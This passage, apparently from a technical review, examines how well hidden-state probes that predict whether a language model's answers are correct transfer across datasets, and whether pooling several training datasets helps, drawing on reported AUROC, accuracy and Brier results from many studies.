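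This result overstates how badly an ordinary probe would do. The classifiers took the activity of hundreds of thousands of individual neurons as input but had only 1,000 questions per domain. Logistic regression with a penalty that sets most weights to zero selected a small set of neurons, but the selection was unstable. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained with a different random seed, an average of 47% of the neurons selected in either run were selected in both. The code domain also lowers the average when it is the target, because its ceiling was only 0.585.

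### Mathematics and logic

Probes trained on one mathematics dataset transfer fairly well to others. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied models that write out long reasoning and often reach several intermediate answers before the final one. They took the last-layer hidden state at the end of each stretch of reasoning that contained an intermediate answer, and trained a small classifier on these states to predict whether the answer was right. In many cases the best classifier was linear.

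Their sources included GSM8K, the harder competition problems in MATH, and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic questions. The AUROCs for transfer were:

| Model | GSM8K to MATH | MATH to GSM8K | Logic to GSM8K | Logic to MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
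| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

For the 8B Llama model, the ceilings were 0.82 on GSM8K and 0.84 on MATH, so transfer between the two lowered the score by at most 0.04. The logic probe scored 0.05 below the ceiling on GSM8K and 0.10 below it on MATH. Zhang and colleagues fairly conclude that probes do not transfer stably from logic to mathematics, but the logic probes for three of the six models (R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B) scored 0.81 or more on both mathematics datasets. The clearest exception is QwQ-32B, whose MATH probe also did badly on GSM8K. The tables for the other five models repeat the 8B model's ceilings, along with calibration errors that conflict with the values given for each model elsewhere in the paper, so their raw transfer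 scores are safer to use than the stated drops.

Calibration worsened more than ranking. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the probability a probe gives and the share of answers that are right. For the 8B model, it rose from 0.05 to 0.17 on GSM8K and from 0.03 to 0.19 on MATH when the probe was trained on logic questions. Different success rates probably explain much of this increase, since 44% of the intermediate answers in the logic training data were right, compared with 71% in GSM8K and 77% in MATH.

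*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) tests transfer between a second pair of mathematics datasets, GSM8K and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. Its probes are small neural networks that determine when a model should stop working on a problem, and the paper measures accuracy on the problems that the model doesn't abandon. A probe trained on GSM8K came close to the ceiling on OlympiadBench, while one trained on OlympiadBench fell slightly further below the ceiling on GSM8K.

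The same grouping appears for a related property, whether a question can be answered. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that probes for two sets of unanswerable math problems transferred to each other with AUROCs of 0.77–0.97 in all six models. Probes trained on questions to which nobody knows the answer scored about 0.995 on their own dataset but only 0.46–0.57, close to chance, on one of the math sets.

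The overall result in that work also depended on how the layer was chosen. Under a rule set before the first transfer run, a model failed if its mean transfer AUROC was 0.65 or less, or if it fell by at least 0.20. Four of the six models failed when one layer was chosen for its within-dataset scores on all four main datasets. All six failed when the layer was chosen on the training dataset alone, as it has to be when there are no target labels.

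### Hallucination detectors

Some hallucination detectors also transfer poorly to new datasets. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) trained several detectors on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the parts of a model's output that its source text did not support. For Llama 2 7B, logistic regression on hidden states had an AUROC of 0.795 on RAGTruth and 0.514 on SQuAD. More elaborate detectors also dropped to between 0.48 and 0.55.

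Much of the original score came from a cue that SQuAD lacks, the JSON in some of RAGTruth's prompts. RAGTruth combines question answering, summarization and data-to-text, in which the model writes text from structured data in JSON format. The model hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-text outputs, but in only 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries. A rule that flags every data-to-text output, regardless of content, scores 0.71. A linear classifier could recognise the data-to-text prompts from hidden states without error, so a probe trained on all three tasks can do well by detecting JSON.

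Dubanowska and colleagues also trained on one of the three tasks at a time, which removes this cue. The linear probe then averaged only 0.58 on new examples from its own task and about 0.52 on the other two, so it had learned little that could transfer. They had chosen the layer by its score on all three tasks combined, which the JSON cue inflates, so it may have been a poor layer for each task alone.

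*Grounding Probes* (2026) reports a more encouraging result with the same source, RAGTruth. Its probes use hidden states from an observer model, which processes the text but didn't write it. On HaluEval, they scored 0.837–0.943 on question answering, 0.682–0.804 on dialogue and 0.643–0.704 on summarization. The lower dialogue scores are understandable because RAGTruth has no dialogue. But RAGTruth does have summaries, and the probes still scored 0.10–0.17 lower on HaluEval's summaries than on RAGTruth's, so datasets can differ substantially even when they share a task name.

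Better control of overfitting may be one reason for the higher scores. The probes in *Grounding Probes* use only the 512 main directions of variation in the hidden states. This restriction cut the gap between training and test AUROC from 0.09–0.20 to about 0.01, and tuning the penalty on the weights achieved most of the same reduction.

### How much the first dataset leaves to gain

A probe trained on TriviaQA gives a useful ranking on other factual questions, while one trained on TruthfulQA may classify barely better than guessing. Part of this contrast arises because the first result is measured in AUROC and the second in accuracy. Averaged over the five target datasets and six models, the TriviaQA probes' accuracy was 59%, only five points above the 54% from TruthfulQA. The two experiments also used different models, targets and kinds of answer, so they can't isolate the effect of the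 source dataset.

How much a pooling experiment can improve transfer still depends on how well the single-dataset probe already does. The probe trained on TruthfulQA was about 25 points below the 79% that Liu and colleagues got by training on many datasets, including the target. For Llama 3.3 70B, the probe trained on TriviaQA and tested on cities had only one point left to gain, so if adding datasets didn't raise its accuracy, we couldn't conclude anything about whether variety helps in general.

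Adding a second dataset doesn't guarantee better transfer. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), linear probes trained on two of three question-answering datasets did poorly on the third, with clearly meaningful transfer only to TriviaQA. Probes trained on TriviaQA have the most room to improve on targets like GSM8K, where the gap to the ceiling averaged 16 points of accuracy and training on more trivia questions didn't narrow it.

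## Adding datasets when the answers were written for the probe

In two experiments, probes trained on a pool of datasets with written answers transferred much better than probes trained on TruthfulQA alone. Liu and colleagues pooled 41 datasets, and Cho, Wu and colleagues pooled three in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026). Both gains combine the effect of having more datasets with the effect of including some that resemble the targets more closely than TruthfulQA does. Neither experiment shows how many datasets are enough.

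### Forty-one source datasets

Liu and colleagues ran the first large test in 2024. They collected 49 datasets covering 17 tasks, trained on 14 tasks (41 datasets) and kept the other three (eight datasets) for testing. The test tasks were closed-book questions (short factual questions with no passage to consult), news summaries and sentence completion. The training tasks included sentiment analysis, pronoun resolution and arithmetic, and TruthfulQA was one of the 41 training datasets.

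Each example is a prompt with an answer filled in. For a film review, the right answer might be "Positive" and the wrong one "Negative". Wrong answers mostly came from the datasets' own options or from a GPT model. For one dataset of restaurant descriptions, Liu and colleagues instead made them by changing facts in the source data and leaving the description unchanged.

The number 41 slightly overstates the variety. The paper describes only 36 training datasets, even counting the easy and hard parts of the science benchmark ARC separately. The total comes to 41 if each of the six topics in Azaria and Mitchell's set of true and false statements counts as a dataset.

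The probe's input was the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Llama 2 7B Chat, the main model, has 1,024 of them. Liu and colleagues trained a trial probe on each head, kept the few most accurate heads for each training dataset, and joined their outputs at the last token. Probes on whole-layer hidden states were at least 3 points less accurate. Liu and colleagues tuned the probe only on the training tasks, so the targets did not influence its settings.

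With all 41 datasets, logistic regression classified 69.24% of the answers in the unseen tasks correctly, and the difference of means 70.47%. The average accuracies (%) on the eight targets were:

| Method | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 2 13B Chat | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 70.5 | 73.9 | 77.1 |
| Logistic regression | 69.2 | 72.6 | 72.2 |
| Asking the model if the answer is right | 64.8 | 72.7 | 59.1 |
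| Probability the model gives the answer | 60.9 | 66.1 | 64.3 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 77.7 | – | – |

The pooled probes clearly beat asking the model on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. On Llama 2 13B, asking did as well as logistic regression and came within about a point of the difference of means, so this simple alternative is worth testing before grading answers from dozens of datasets.

The difference of means transferred better than logistic regression on all three models. Liu and colleagues suggest the method is less likely to fit quirks of the training data because it involves no optimisation. It scored only 50.71% when trained on TruthfulQA alone, so pooling added almost 20 points. Some of that gain could come from a better threshold rather than a better ranking of answers, because the paper labels an answer correct when the weighted sum $\theta^\top h$ is positive, with no offset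 fitted to the data.

Fine-tuning the model on the same data reached 77.67% accuracy, so the pool contained more useful information than the probes could use. When Liu and colleagues applied the original probes, without retraining, to the fine-tuned model's hidden states, accuracy rose to 75.16% for logistic regression and 74.46% for the difference of means. This suggests that the original model's hidden states, and not only the directions the probes had learned, were limiting the probes' accuracy.

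### The curve from one task to fourteen

When Liu and colleagues increased the number of training tasks from one to 14, average accuracy on the unseen tasks generally rose. With one task, fine-tuning did worse than the probes, but it did much better with a varied pool. This makes sense because a method flexible enough to fit one dataset's quirks benefits more from data that doesn't share them.

The paper plots this curve but gives exact accuracies only for the full pool. If the first task was about as weak a source as TruthfulQA, accuracy rose about 15 points over nearly four doublings of the number of tasks, or about 4 points per doubling. That average can't be used to locate a plateau because it doesn't show whether most of the gain came from the first few tasks.

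Even an exact curve would be hard to interpret, because adding tasks also added training examples. The number of examples probably mattered little, since the full pool did about as well with ten examples per dataset as with 800. The order in which tasks were added could matter more. About half of the training tasks are forms of question answering, and three of the eight targets are closed-book question sets, so the curve could jump whenever the most relevant of these tasks was added. Liu and colleagues don't describe repeating the test with the tasks in other orders.

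### Adding related datasets to a large pool

The cross-domain probe, which adds datasets from the target's task, and the in-domain probe, which also adds the target's own data, provide exact numbers for what happens beyond 41 datasets. For logistic regression on Llama 2 7B Chat, averaging the accuracies (%) by task gives:

| Target task | TruthfulQA only | 41 datasets from other tasks | Related datasets added | Target's own data added |
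|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book questions (3 datasets) | 55.5 | 70.7 | 71.9 | 74.9 |
| News summaries (2 datasets) | 55.2 | 72.3 | 75.5 | 93.0 |
| Sentence completion (3 datasets) | 52.9 | 65.7 | 68.1 | 73.9 |
| All eight | 54.4 | 69.2 | 71.4 | 79.1 |

Accuracy on the closed-book questions looks most like a plateau. The 41 datasets from other tasks closed 79% of the accuracy gap between the probe trained on TruthfulQA alone and the in-domain probe. Adding the two related datasets then raised accuracy by 1.1 points, and adding the target's own data raised it by another 3.0.

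However, the pool already contained near-copies of two of these three targets, the long-answer versions of Natural Questions and TriviaQA. SciQ, a set of school science questions, is the only closed-book target without one. It gained 2.6 points from the related datasets, while Natural Questions gained 0.8 and TriviaQA 0.1. We would expect this pattern if the near-copies had already supplied most of what the related datasets could add, although a single dataset is weak evidence.

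The comparison also can't show where the plateau began. It measures the gain from adding two datasets to 41, and that gain would be just as small whether accuracy had levelled off at five datasets or at 35.

Unlike the ceilings used so far, the in-domain probe trains on the whole pool rather than on the target alone. At most 800 of the pool's more than 30,000 examples come from the target, so a probe trained only on the target might do better, and the 79% may be too high.

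This problem is worse for the difference of means. It averages over all the training examples, so one more dataset gets a weight of only about 2%. On the closed-book questions, it scored 71.0% with the 41 datasets, 71.1% with the related datasets and 71.4% with the target's own data. These nearly equal scores are weak evidence of whether the target's data contained anything more to learn, because the method could hardly use it.

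For news summaries, pooling closed less than half of the gap, but the in-domain score of 93.0% may be inflated. The right summaries came from the original datasets and GPT-4 Turbo wrote all the wrong ones, so a probe trained on examples from the target could do well by recognising GPT-4's style. That style might also help a pooled probe wherever GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers in both the source and the target. It can't explain the whole benefit of pooling, because SciQ's wrong answers come from its own multiple-choice options, and the pooled probe was still 26 points more accurate there than a probe trained on TruthfulQA alone.

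Adding a related dataset can also reduce accuracy. When CNN/Daily Mail was added to the pool, accuracy on XSum, the other summary dataset, fell from 75.8% to 67.7% for the difference of means and from 78.7% to 58.2% for the fine-tuned model. Logistic regression improved slightly, from 64.0% to 65.6%. A shifted threshold could account for drops this large.

### Three source datasets

Cho and colleagues measured AUROC, so a badly placed threshold can't explain their results. Their main comparison uses TruthfulQA, SciQ, CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and FEVER (factual claims to verify). They fed the models written answers and took the hidden state at the last token. They then used partial least squares, which finds the directions in which the hidden states vary most closely with the labels, to reduce each state to five numbers for a linear probe.

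They first trained a probe on TruthfulQA and tested it on the other three datasets. They then left out each of those three in turn and trained on the remaining datasets, so each pooled probe had three sources. The average AUROCs on the three targets were:

| Model | TruthfulQA only | Three sources | Ceiling | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 0.660 | 0.905 | 0.934 | 89% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.532 | 0.848 | 0.898 | 86% |
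| Mistral 7B | 0.394 | 0.806 | 0.912 | 80% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.648 | 0.799 | 0.901 | 60% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.621 | 0.729 | 0.870 | 43% |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.509 | 0.561 | 0.728 | 24% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.501 | 0.538 | 0.704 | 18% |
| GPT-2 | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.677 | 2% |

The ceilings here are averages of the scores that Cho and colleagues got by training on each target itself, with eight dimensions instead of five. The "In-Dom" column in their table of transfer results gives the TruthfulQA probe's score on TruthfulQA, which doesn't limit how well a probe can do on SciQ or FEVER. Using that score as the ceiling would put the share of the gap closed at 102% for Qwen2 7B and 47% for Llama 3.2 3B.

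For the five instruction-tuned models, three sources closed between 43% and 89% of the gap on average, but the gains varied by target. For Llama 3.2 3B, pooling raised AUROC by 0.24 on SciQ and 0.23 on CommonsenseQA, but the average gain was 0.15, which implies no gain on FEVER.

The largest gain, for Mistral 7B, is also the least certain. Its single-source score of 0.394 is below chance, and Cho and colleagues report that its transfer scores had a standard deviation of about 0.20 across random seeds. The other seven models have single-source scores between 0.50 and 0.66.

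A second set of single-source results in the same paper gives higher scores for the six models it covers. For Qwen2 1.5B, the average over the three targets is 0.647 instead of 0.532, which reduces the gain from pooling to 0.20 from 0.32. For GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, the average is 0.558, about as good as or better than their pooled probes. With these scores, the larger models still gain from pooling, but there is no good evidence that the GPT-2 models do.

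The three GPT-2 models may gain so little because they are small, with fewer than a billion parameters each, or because they have no instruction tuning. Cho and colleagues can't separate the two explanations, since the other five models are both larger and instruction-tuned. The probes also had less signal to find in the GPT-2 models. Even probes trained on SciQ or CommonsenseQA itself scored only 0.61–0.69 on them, perhaps because such small models don't know many of the answers.

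Reducing the hidden states to five numbers improved transfer without any new data. On Qwen2 7B, a TruthfulQA probe that used all 3,584 numbers averaged 0.55 on the three targets, and one that used five averaged 0.68. That gain is more than a third of the gap between the full-size probe and the pooled probe's 0.905. Cho and colleagues used five numbers for both the single-source and the pooled probes, so the reduction doesn't distort their comparison. But anyone who adds datasets and reduces the dimensions at the same time could easily attribute both gains to the datasets.

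Each dataset supplied 640–1,280 examples, so the pooled probes also had about three times as many. The extra examples probably explain little of the gain. When Cho and colleagues increased the labels for a TruthfulQA probe on Qwen2 7B from 200 to 400, its AUROC on new TruthfulQA questions rose by only 0.016.

Cho and colleagues excluded the hallucination benchmark HaluEval from the averages because its combination of question, passage and answer is so unlike TruthfulQA's format. The TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, while probes trained on HaluEval scored about 0.98. The paper reports no pooled score for HaluEval. The result for three sources therefore applies to short questions and claims, and it may not extend to targets with a very different format.

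### More datasets or better-matched ones

Both experiments start from TruthfulQA alone, so the gain might come from adding one better-matched source. In Cho and colleagues' test on SciQ, the three sources are TruthfulQA, FEVER and CommonsenseQA, which, like SciQ, takes its wrong answers from multiple-choice options. If a probe trained on CommonsenseQA alone did as well on SciQ as the pooled probe, the whole gain would come from replacing TruthfulQA with a better source.

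Training on each of the other single sources would test this. With four datasets and three targets, this requires only six more source-target pairs, and the hidden states already exist.

Probes trained on a single source of written statements can transfer well, as they did for the five types of statement in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, which leaves little for pooling to add. That test was probably easier than most, because Gemini 3 Pro generated the statements for four of the five types, in matched true and false pairs. The paper also reports that a probe trained on all its datasets together does well on all of them, including kinds of lying on which single-source probes fail. But that probe had training examples from every dataset it was tested on, so the result shows that one direction can fit all the datasets, but not that a pooled probe transfers to an unseen dataset.

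Variety within a source may matter too. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), probes trained on word definitions transferred better than probes trained on the locations of cities. The paper attributes this to the wider range of topics among the definitions. A single broad dataset might therefore provide some of the benefit of several narrow ones.

The objection is weaker against the curve in Liu and colleagues' experiment, because that curve compares pools of different sizes with each other as well as with TruthfulQA. Its general rise up to 14 tasks is some evidence that adding tasks helps. But the rise could come from greater variety or from the higher chance that a larger pool contains a task similar to each target.

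No published experiment seems to compare three sources with forty on the same targets. The two experiments share only one target, SciQ. On Llama 2 7B Chat, training on 41 datasets closed 81% of the SciQ gap between a probe trained on TruthfulQA alone and the in-domain probe. On Qwen2 7B, training on three datasets raised SciQ AUROC by 0.31, roughly the whole gap to the ceiling. This suggests that three datasets can be enough when the target is a standard set of factual questions. It doesn't show that three are better than 41, because the models, scores and ceilings all differ.

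Newer tests of deception probes also give little reason to expect large gains from variety alone. *Telling FIBS* (2026) held the number of training examples fixed and found that, once there were 15,000, adding more families of training data changed the average AUROC by at most 0.015. In *Did you lie?* (2026), a lie detector's median accuracy across 31 models was about the same with a more varied training set (0.81) as with a less varied one (0.84). Detecting lies is a different problem from predicting correctness, so these results are only indirect evidence.

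A probe may need a different number of datasets for a model's own answers than for answers written for the probe. Cho and colleagues tested both kinds of answer on CommonsenseQA, where the chosen letter can be graded exactly. On Qwen2 7B, their detector scored an AUROC of 0.957 on written answers and 0.688 on the model's own answers.

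## Adding datasets when the model answers for itself

A correctness probe in real use has to judge the model's own answers, but there is less evidence that pooling datasets works for these than for written answers. In the broadest test so far, probes trained on six datasets still did much worse on a seventh than a probe trained on the seventh. Smaller tests found gains on some targets and losses on others. Some of those gains probably came from better estimates of how often the model succeeds, not from better ranking of its answers.

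### Why own answers are harder to judge

A false statement written for an experiment is often one the model would never produce, such as that zebras move by flying. Servedio and colleagues measured how much this matters by rebuilding Azaria and Mitchell's set of true and false statements. The original false statements mostly used a random wrong value. For the new ones, they chose wrong values that the model found almost as likely as the right one, or even likelier, and they dropped facts that the model didn't seem to know. They then compared accuracy on both sets with accuracy on the models' own TriviaQA answers:

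| Training answers | Test answers | Llama 2 7B | OPT 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random false values | Random false values | 83% | 72% |
| Random false values | Plausible false values | 74% | 65% |
| Plausible false values | Plausible false values | 77% | 64% |
| Own answers | Own answers | 59% | 58% |

The statement scores are averages over the five topics that both sets cover, using layer 16 for Llama and layer 20 for OPT. Making the false statements plausible accounted for 6–9 of the 24 points lost between the first row and the last for Llama, and about half of the 14 points lost for OPT. The rest of the drop came with the switch to the model's own answers, though part of that reflects the choice to keep only questions that the model got right about half the time.

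The own-answer test also shows that the number of sources can be a poor measure of variety. TriviaQA's questions come from 14 quiz websites, so training on 13 of them could count as using 13 sources, even though all the questions are trivia. Servedio and colleagues trained on 13 sites and tested on the remaining one. Accuracy for Llama ranged from 54% to 65%, depending on which site was held out.

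Probes trained on written statements can still work on text the model generated. When Servedio and colleagues repeated another of Azaria and Mitchell's tests, such probes scored an AUROC of 0.77 on 245 sentences generated by OPT. Their accuracy was 64% at the usual threshold of 0.5 and 73% at a threshold near 0.9. The best layer was layer 20 for written statements and the last layer for generated ones. Anyone who chooses the layer and threshold using written statements may therefore underestimate how well the ranking transfers.

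In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) marked hallucinations in text that a model had generated and in reference texts that people had edited to add errors. Probes trained on the edited errors did poorly at detecting the model's own hallucinations.

### Early tests with several tasks

The best evidence that pooling datasets helps when the model answers for itself comes from Kadavath and colleagues' 2022 work on P(IK), the probability that a model knows the answer. They trained one predictor on TriviaQA alone and another on TriviaQA, arithmetic, Python programming and LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. On GSM8K, which neither predictor saw in training, the AUROC was 0.624 with one task and 0.752 with four, and the Brier score fell from 0.200 to 0.121.

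AUROC measures ranking, so a change in the overall level of the probabilities can't explain the rise of 0.128. But two of the three added tasks, arithmetic and programming, are much closer to math word problems than trivia is. A predictor trained on arithmetic alone might have done as well, and Kadavath and colleagues don't report one. The GSM8K score is also noisy because few problems counted as known, meaning that the model got them right on more than half of its tries.

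The result may not apply to an ordinary probe either, because Kadavath and colleagues retrained the whole 52-billion-parameter model. With written answers, a varied pool of datasets helped retraining more than it helped a linear probe.

The four-task predictor also did much better on LAMBADA (AUROC 0.853, up from 0.606) and on programming (0.881, up from 0.687). Both increases are larger than the one on GSM8K, but they come from training on the target tasks rather than from transfer. Adding the other tasks also slightly raised the AUROC on TriviaQA, from 0.864 to 0.873.

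CH-Wang and colleagues tested probes on three tasks in which a model must stay faithful to a source text. According to Azizian and colleagues, the probes failed to transfer to other tasks, whether they were trained on one task or two. Azizian and colleagues examined whether a larger mixture would do better.

### Six source datasets and an unseen seventh

Azizian and colleagues used the seven datasets from their single-source tests (TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SimpleQA, SQuAD, BioASQ, GSM8K and SVAMP) and again trained after-answer probes, with a language model grading the answers. For each dataset in turn, they compared three probes:

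- one trained on the target dataset alone, which gives the ceiling
- one trained on the other six datasets
- one trained on all seven

The probe trained on the other six datasets had a much lower AUROC than the ceiling on every target, while the probe trained on all seven was only slightly below it. Azizian and colleagues present the scores as bar charts and describe the drops as substantial. They found similar results for Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi 4 Mini, at two layers and two token positions in each.

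The seven-dataset probe did well, so a single linear probe can work for all seven datasets at once. The six-dataset probe's problem was therefore its lack of data from the target dataset. A more complex classifier trained on the same six datasets did no better.

At its default threshold, Azizian and colleagues' six-dataset probe accepted an average of 52% of the right answers and 34% of the wrong ones. If right and wrong answers count equally, that is an accuracy of 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. The threshold was far off for some targets, and in the worst fifth of cases the probe accepted at least 69% of the wrong answers.

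Pooling may still help despite these results. Azizian and colleagues compare the pooled probe with the ceiling but not with the average single-source probe, so we can't tell how much of the gap pooling six datasets closed. For example, if single-source probes averaged 0.60 and the ceiling were 0.80, a pooled score of 0.70 would be substantially below the ceiling but still a useful gain over a single source.

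The drop on TriviaQA is surprising because its training pool included Natural Questions, and a probe trained on Natural Questions alone transfers well to TriviaQA. Adding less related datasets, such as the two on mathematics, may have shifted the pooled probe away from the direction that works for trivia. If so, someone building a probe for trivia would do better with one well-chosen source than with all six.

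How the datasets were combined may also have hurt transfer. Azizian and colleagues found that the hidden states from most datasets form separate clusters, and that the difference between right and wrong answers is small compared with that between datasets. They don't report balancing the share of right answers across datasets, so the probe may have partly learned to tell easy datasets from hard ones. A balanced pool of the same six datasets might transfer better.

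### Adding mathematics to trivia

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of adding one dataset in a smaller experiment. They trained before-answer probes on TriviaQA, on GSM8K, and on both, then tested them on five unseen target datasets: SimpleQA, two sets of competition mathematics (MATH and the harder AIME), and two sets of exam questions (MMLU and the harder GPQA). The table gives Brier scores (lower is better), which compare each probe's predictions with the share of 100 sampled answers that were right. "Target itself" refers to a probe trained on the target dataset and serves as the ceiling.

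| Model | Trained on | SimpleQA | MATH | AIME | MMLU | GPQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | TriviaQA | 0.040 | 0.155 | 0.132 | 0.121 | 0.123 | 0.114 |
| | GSM8K | 0.604 | 0.050 | 0.162 | 0.114 | 0.164 | 0.219 |
| | Both | 0.040 | 0.055 | 0.113 | 0.130 | 0.114 | 0.090 |
| | Target itself | 0.013 | 0.037 | 0.109 | 0.100 | 0.107 | 0.073 |
| Qwen3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.059 | 0.127 | 0.108 | 0.126 | 0.137 | 0.111 |
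| | GSM8K | 0.518 | 0.068 | 0.157 | 0.112 | 0.160 | 0.203 |
| | Both | 0.061 | 0.138 | 0.095 | 0.142 | 0.168 | 0.121 |
| | Target itself | 0.031 | 0.047 | 0.058 | 0.099 | 0.157 | 0.078 |
| gpt-oss-20b | TriviaQA | 0.089 | 0.028 | 0.151 | 0.107 | 0.151 | 0.105 |
| | GSM8K | 0.863 | 0.040 | 0.125 | 0.133 | 0.227 | 0.277 |
| | Both | 0.071 | 0.055 | 0.118 | 0.082 | 0.126 | 0.090 |
| | Target itself | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.097 | 0.088 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

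Yang and colleagues conclude that mixing datasets helps on new datasets from the same two fields, such as SimpleQA and MATH, but not reliably on MMLU and GPQA. Their scores only partly support the claim that it helps within those two fields. Compared with using TriviaQA alone, adding GSM8K improved the MATH score for Olmo but worsened it for the other two models. On SimpleQA, it clearly helped only gpt-oss-20b. It helped all three models only on AIME.

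Their summary is based on the mixed probe often having the best or second-best score, but with only three probes compared, second-best is the middle score. On MATH, the mixed probe did worse than the GSM8K probe for every model.

The size of the gain depends on the baseline. Measured from the average of the two single-source probes, the mixed probe closed 82% of the gap to the ceiling for Olmo, 46% for Qwen3 and 87% for gpt-oss-20b. Most of that gain comes from the GSM8K probe's very low scores on SimpleQA, which pull the average down. Measured from the TriviaQA probe alone, the relevant baseline for someone who already has TriviaQA, adding GSM8K closed 59% of the gap for Olmo and 51% for gpt-oss-20b but widened it by 30% for Qwen3.

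Extra data may explain some of the gain. Each source supplied 7,473 questions, so if Yang and colleagues used both sets in full, the mixed probe had twice as many training questions as the others. Training size also affects the ceilings. The GPQA probe had only 348 training questions, and the mixed probe beat it for gpt-oss-20b.

On TriviaQA and GSM8K, the two datasets it was trained on, the mixed probe's Brier score was never more than 0.005 worse than that of the probe trained on that dataset alone. This agrees with Azizian and colleagues' result for all seven datasets. One probe can cover several datasets it was trained on, but this is little evidence of how well it will do on a new one.

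### Better ranking or better success rates

The Brier score can improve because a probe ranks questions better or because its probabilities move closer to the model's success rate. Yang and colleagues report no ranking scores for the mixed probe, but their other results allow a rough comparison with a constant forecast. This forecast gives every question in a dataset the same probability, equal to the model's success rate on that dataset, so it can't rank the questions.

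The constant forecast's Brier score is the variance $\sigma^2$ of the questions' individual success rates. Yang and colleagues give the score of random guesses between 0 and 1, and the variance follows from it:

$$\sigma^2 = \text{Brier}_{\text{random}} - \tfrac{1}{3} + \bar\mu(1-\bar\mu)$$

Here $\bar\mu$ is the model's success rate on the dataset. For Olmo on MATH, the random score is 0.294 and the success rate is 90%, so the constant forecast scores about 0.05. Olmo solves 93% of GSM8K problems, and a probe that had learned only to predict 0.93 for any math problem would also score about 0.05 on MATH. The mixed probe scored 0.055, so it could have improved on the TriviaQA probe's 0.155 without being able to tell easy MATH problems from hard ones.

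On SimpleQA, the mixed probe did worse than a constant forecast for all three models. The models get only 2–4% of these questions right, and $\sigma^2$ can't exceed $\bar\mu(1-\bar\mu)$, so the constant forecast scores at most 0.019 for Olmo, 0.030 for Qwen3 and 0.037 for gpt-oss-20b. The mixed probe scored 0.040, 0.061 and 0.071. Even probes trained on SimpleQA ranked its questions poorly, with rank correlations of 0.16, 0.03 and 0.16.

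Some of the other gains look more like better ranking. For gpt-oss-20b on MMLU, the best constant forecast would score about 0.10, while the TriviaQA probe scored 0.107 and the mixed probe 0.082. On AIME, the probe's score for Qwen3 improved from 0.108 to 0.095. Learning from GSM8K that math is usually easy should have made that score worse, because Qwen3 solves only 21% of the AIME problems. AIME has only 90 test questions, so this result is weak evidence.

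Success rates can also dominate the results of transfer tests that use a threshold. *HalluScan* (2026) set thresholds for six hallucination detectors on one domain and applied them to others. Models hallucinated in 93% of the science samples but 2.5% of the commonsense ones. Thresholds set on domains with many hallucinations gave F1 scores (which combine the share of hallucinations caught with the share of flags that are correct) of 0.82–0.85 on similar domains and 0.06 on commonsense. Flagging every commonsense answer would score about 0.05.

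An experiment that pools datasets of the model's own answers should therefore report AUROC for each target as well as the Brier score. Kadavath and colleagues' result on GSM8K is the only gain described here for a model's own answers that directly shows better ranking on an unseen dataset.

### What the first dataset may already teach

If a probe learns most of what transfers from its first dataset, adding more datasets would help little on distant targets. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, September 2026) gives some support for this. The study fine-tuned ten models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Each predictor was a linear probe trained together with a small set of weights added to the model. It was trained on one of five datasets, drawn from general science, medicine and arithmetic, and tested on all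 five, so the study has no results for training on pooled datasets.

Yax and colleagues compared the predictions with two quantities. One was accuracy, the probability that the model gives to the right option. The other was output consistency, which measures how strongly the model favours some options over others, whether or not they are right:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the $M$ options. If a model gives 0.97 to one of four options and 0.01 to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88. If the favoured option is wrong, the model's accuracy is only 0.01.

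The predictions followed accuracy more closely than consistency on questions similar to the training data, but the reverse was true on more distant questions. For example, when predictors were trained on arithmetic, their correlation with accuracy was 0.23 higher than their correlation with consistency on arithmetic tests, but 0.14 lower on science and medicine. The models learned to track consistency early in training, and this carried over to every dataset, whereas they learned to track accuracy later and only on questions similar to the training data.

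This suggests how a pooled probe's score might change as datasets are added. One dataset could be enough to learn consistency, which is useful on any target because confident answers are right more often. Each further dataset would then help mainly on questions like its own. The score on a distant target would level off early, below the ceiling, and jump when a closely related dataset was added. The probe would also miss the model's confident errors, no matter how many unrelated datasets were in the pool.

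Kadavath and colleagues' GSM8K result fits this account only if the gain came from the related tasks, arithmetic and programming. The account is based on multiple-choice questions that models answered without written reasoning, and long answers may contain other signs of error that a varied pool of datasets could help a probe learn.

### Endpoints without a curve

No published study seems to follow own-answer probes from one source dataset to many on the same targets. Yang and colleagues compared one source with two, Kadavath and colleagues compared one with four, and Azizian and colleagues compared six with the ceiling. An early plateau for own answers is therefore inferred from these separate comparisons and has not been measured. Six sources were not enough to reach the ceiling, but that result doesn't show whether the score had levelled off or was still rising slowly.

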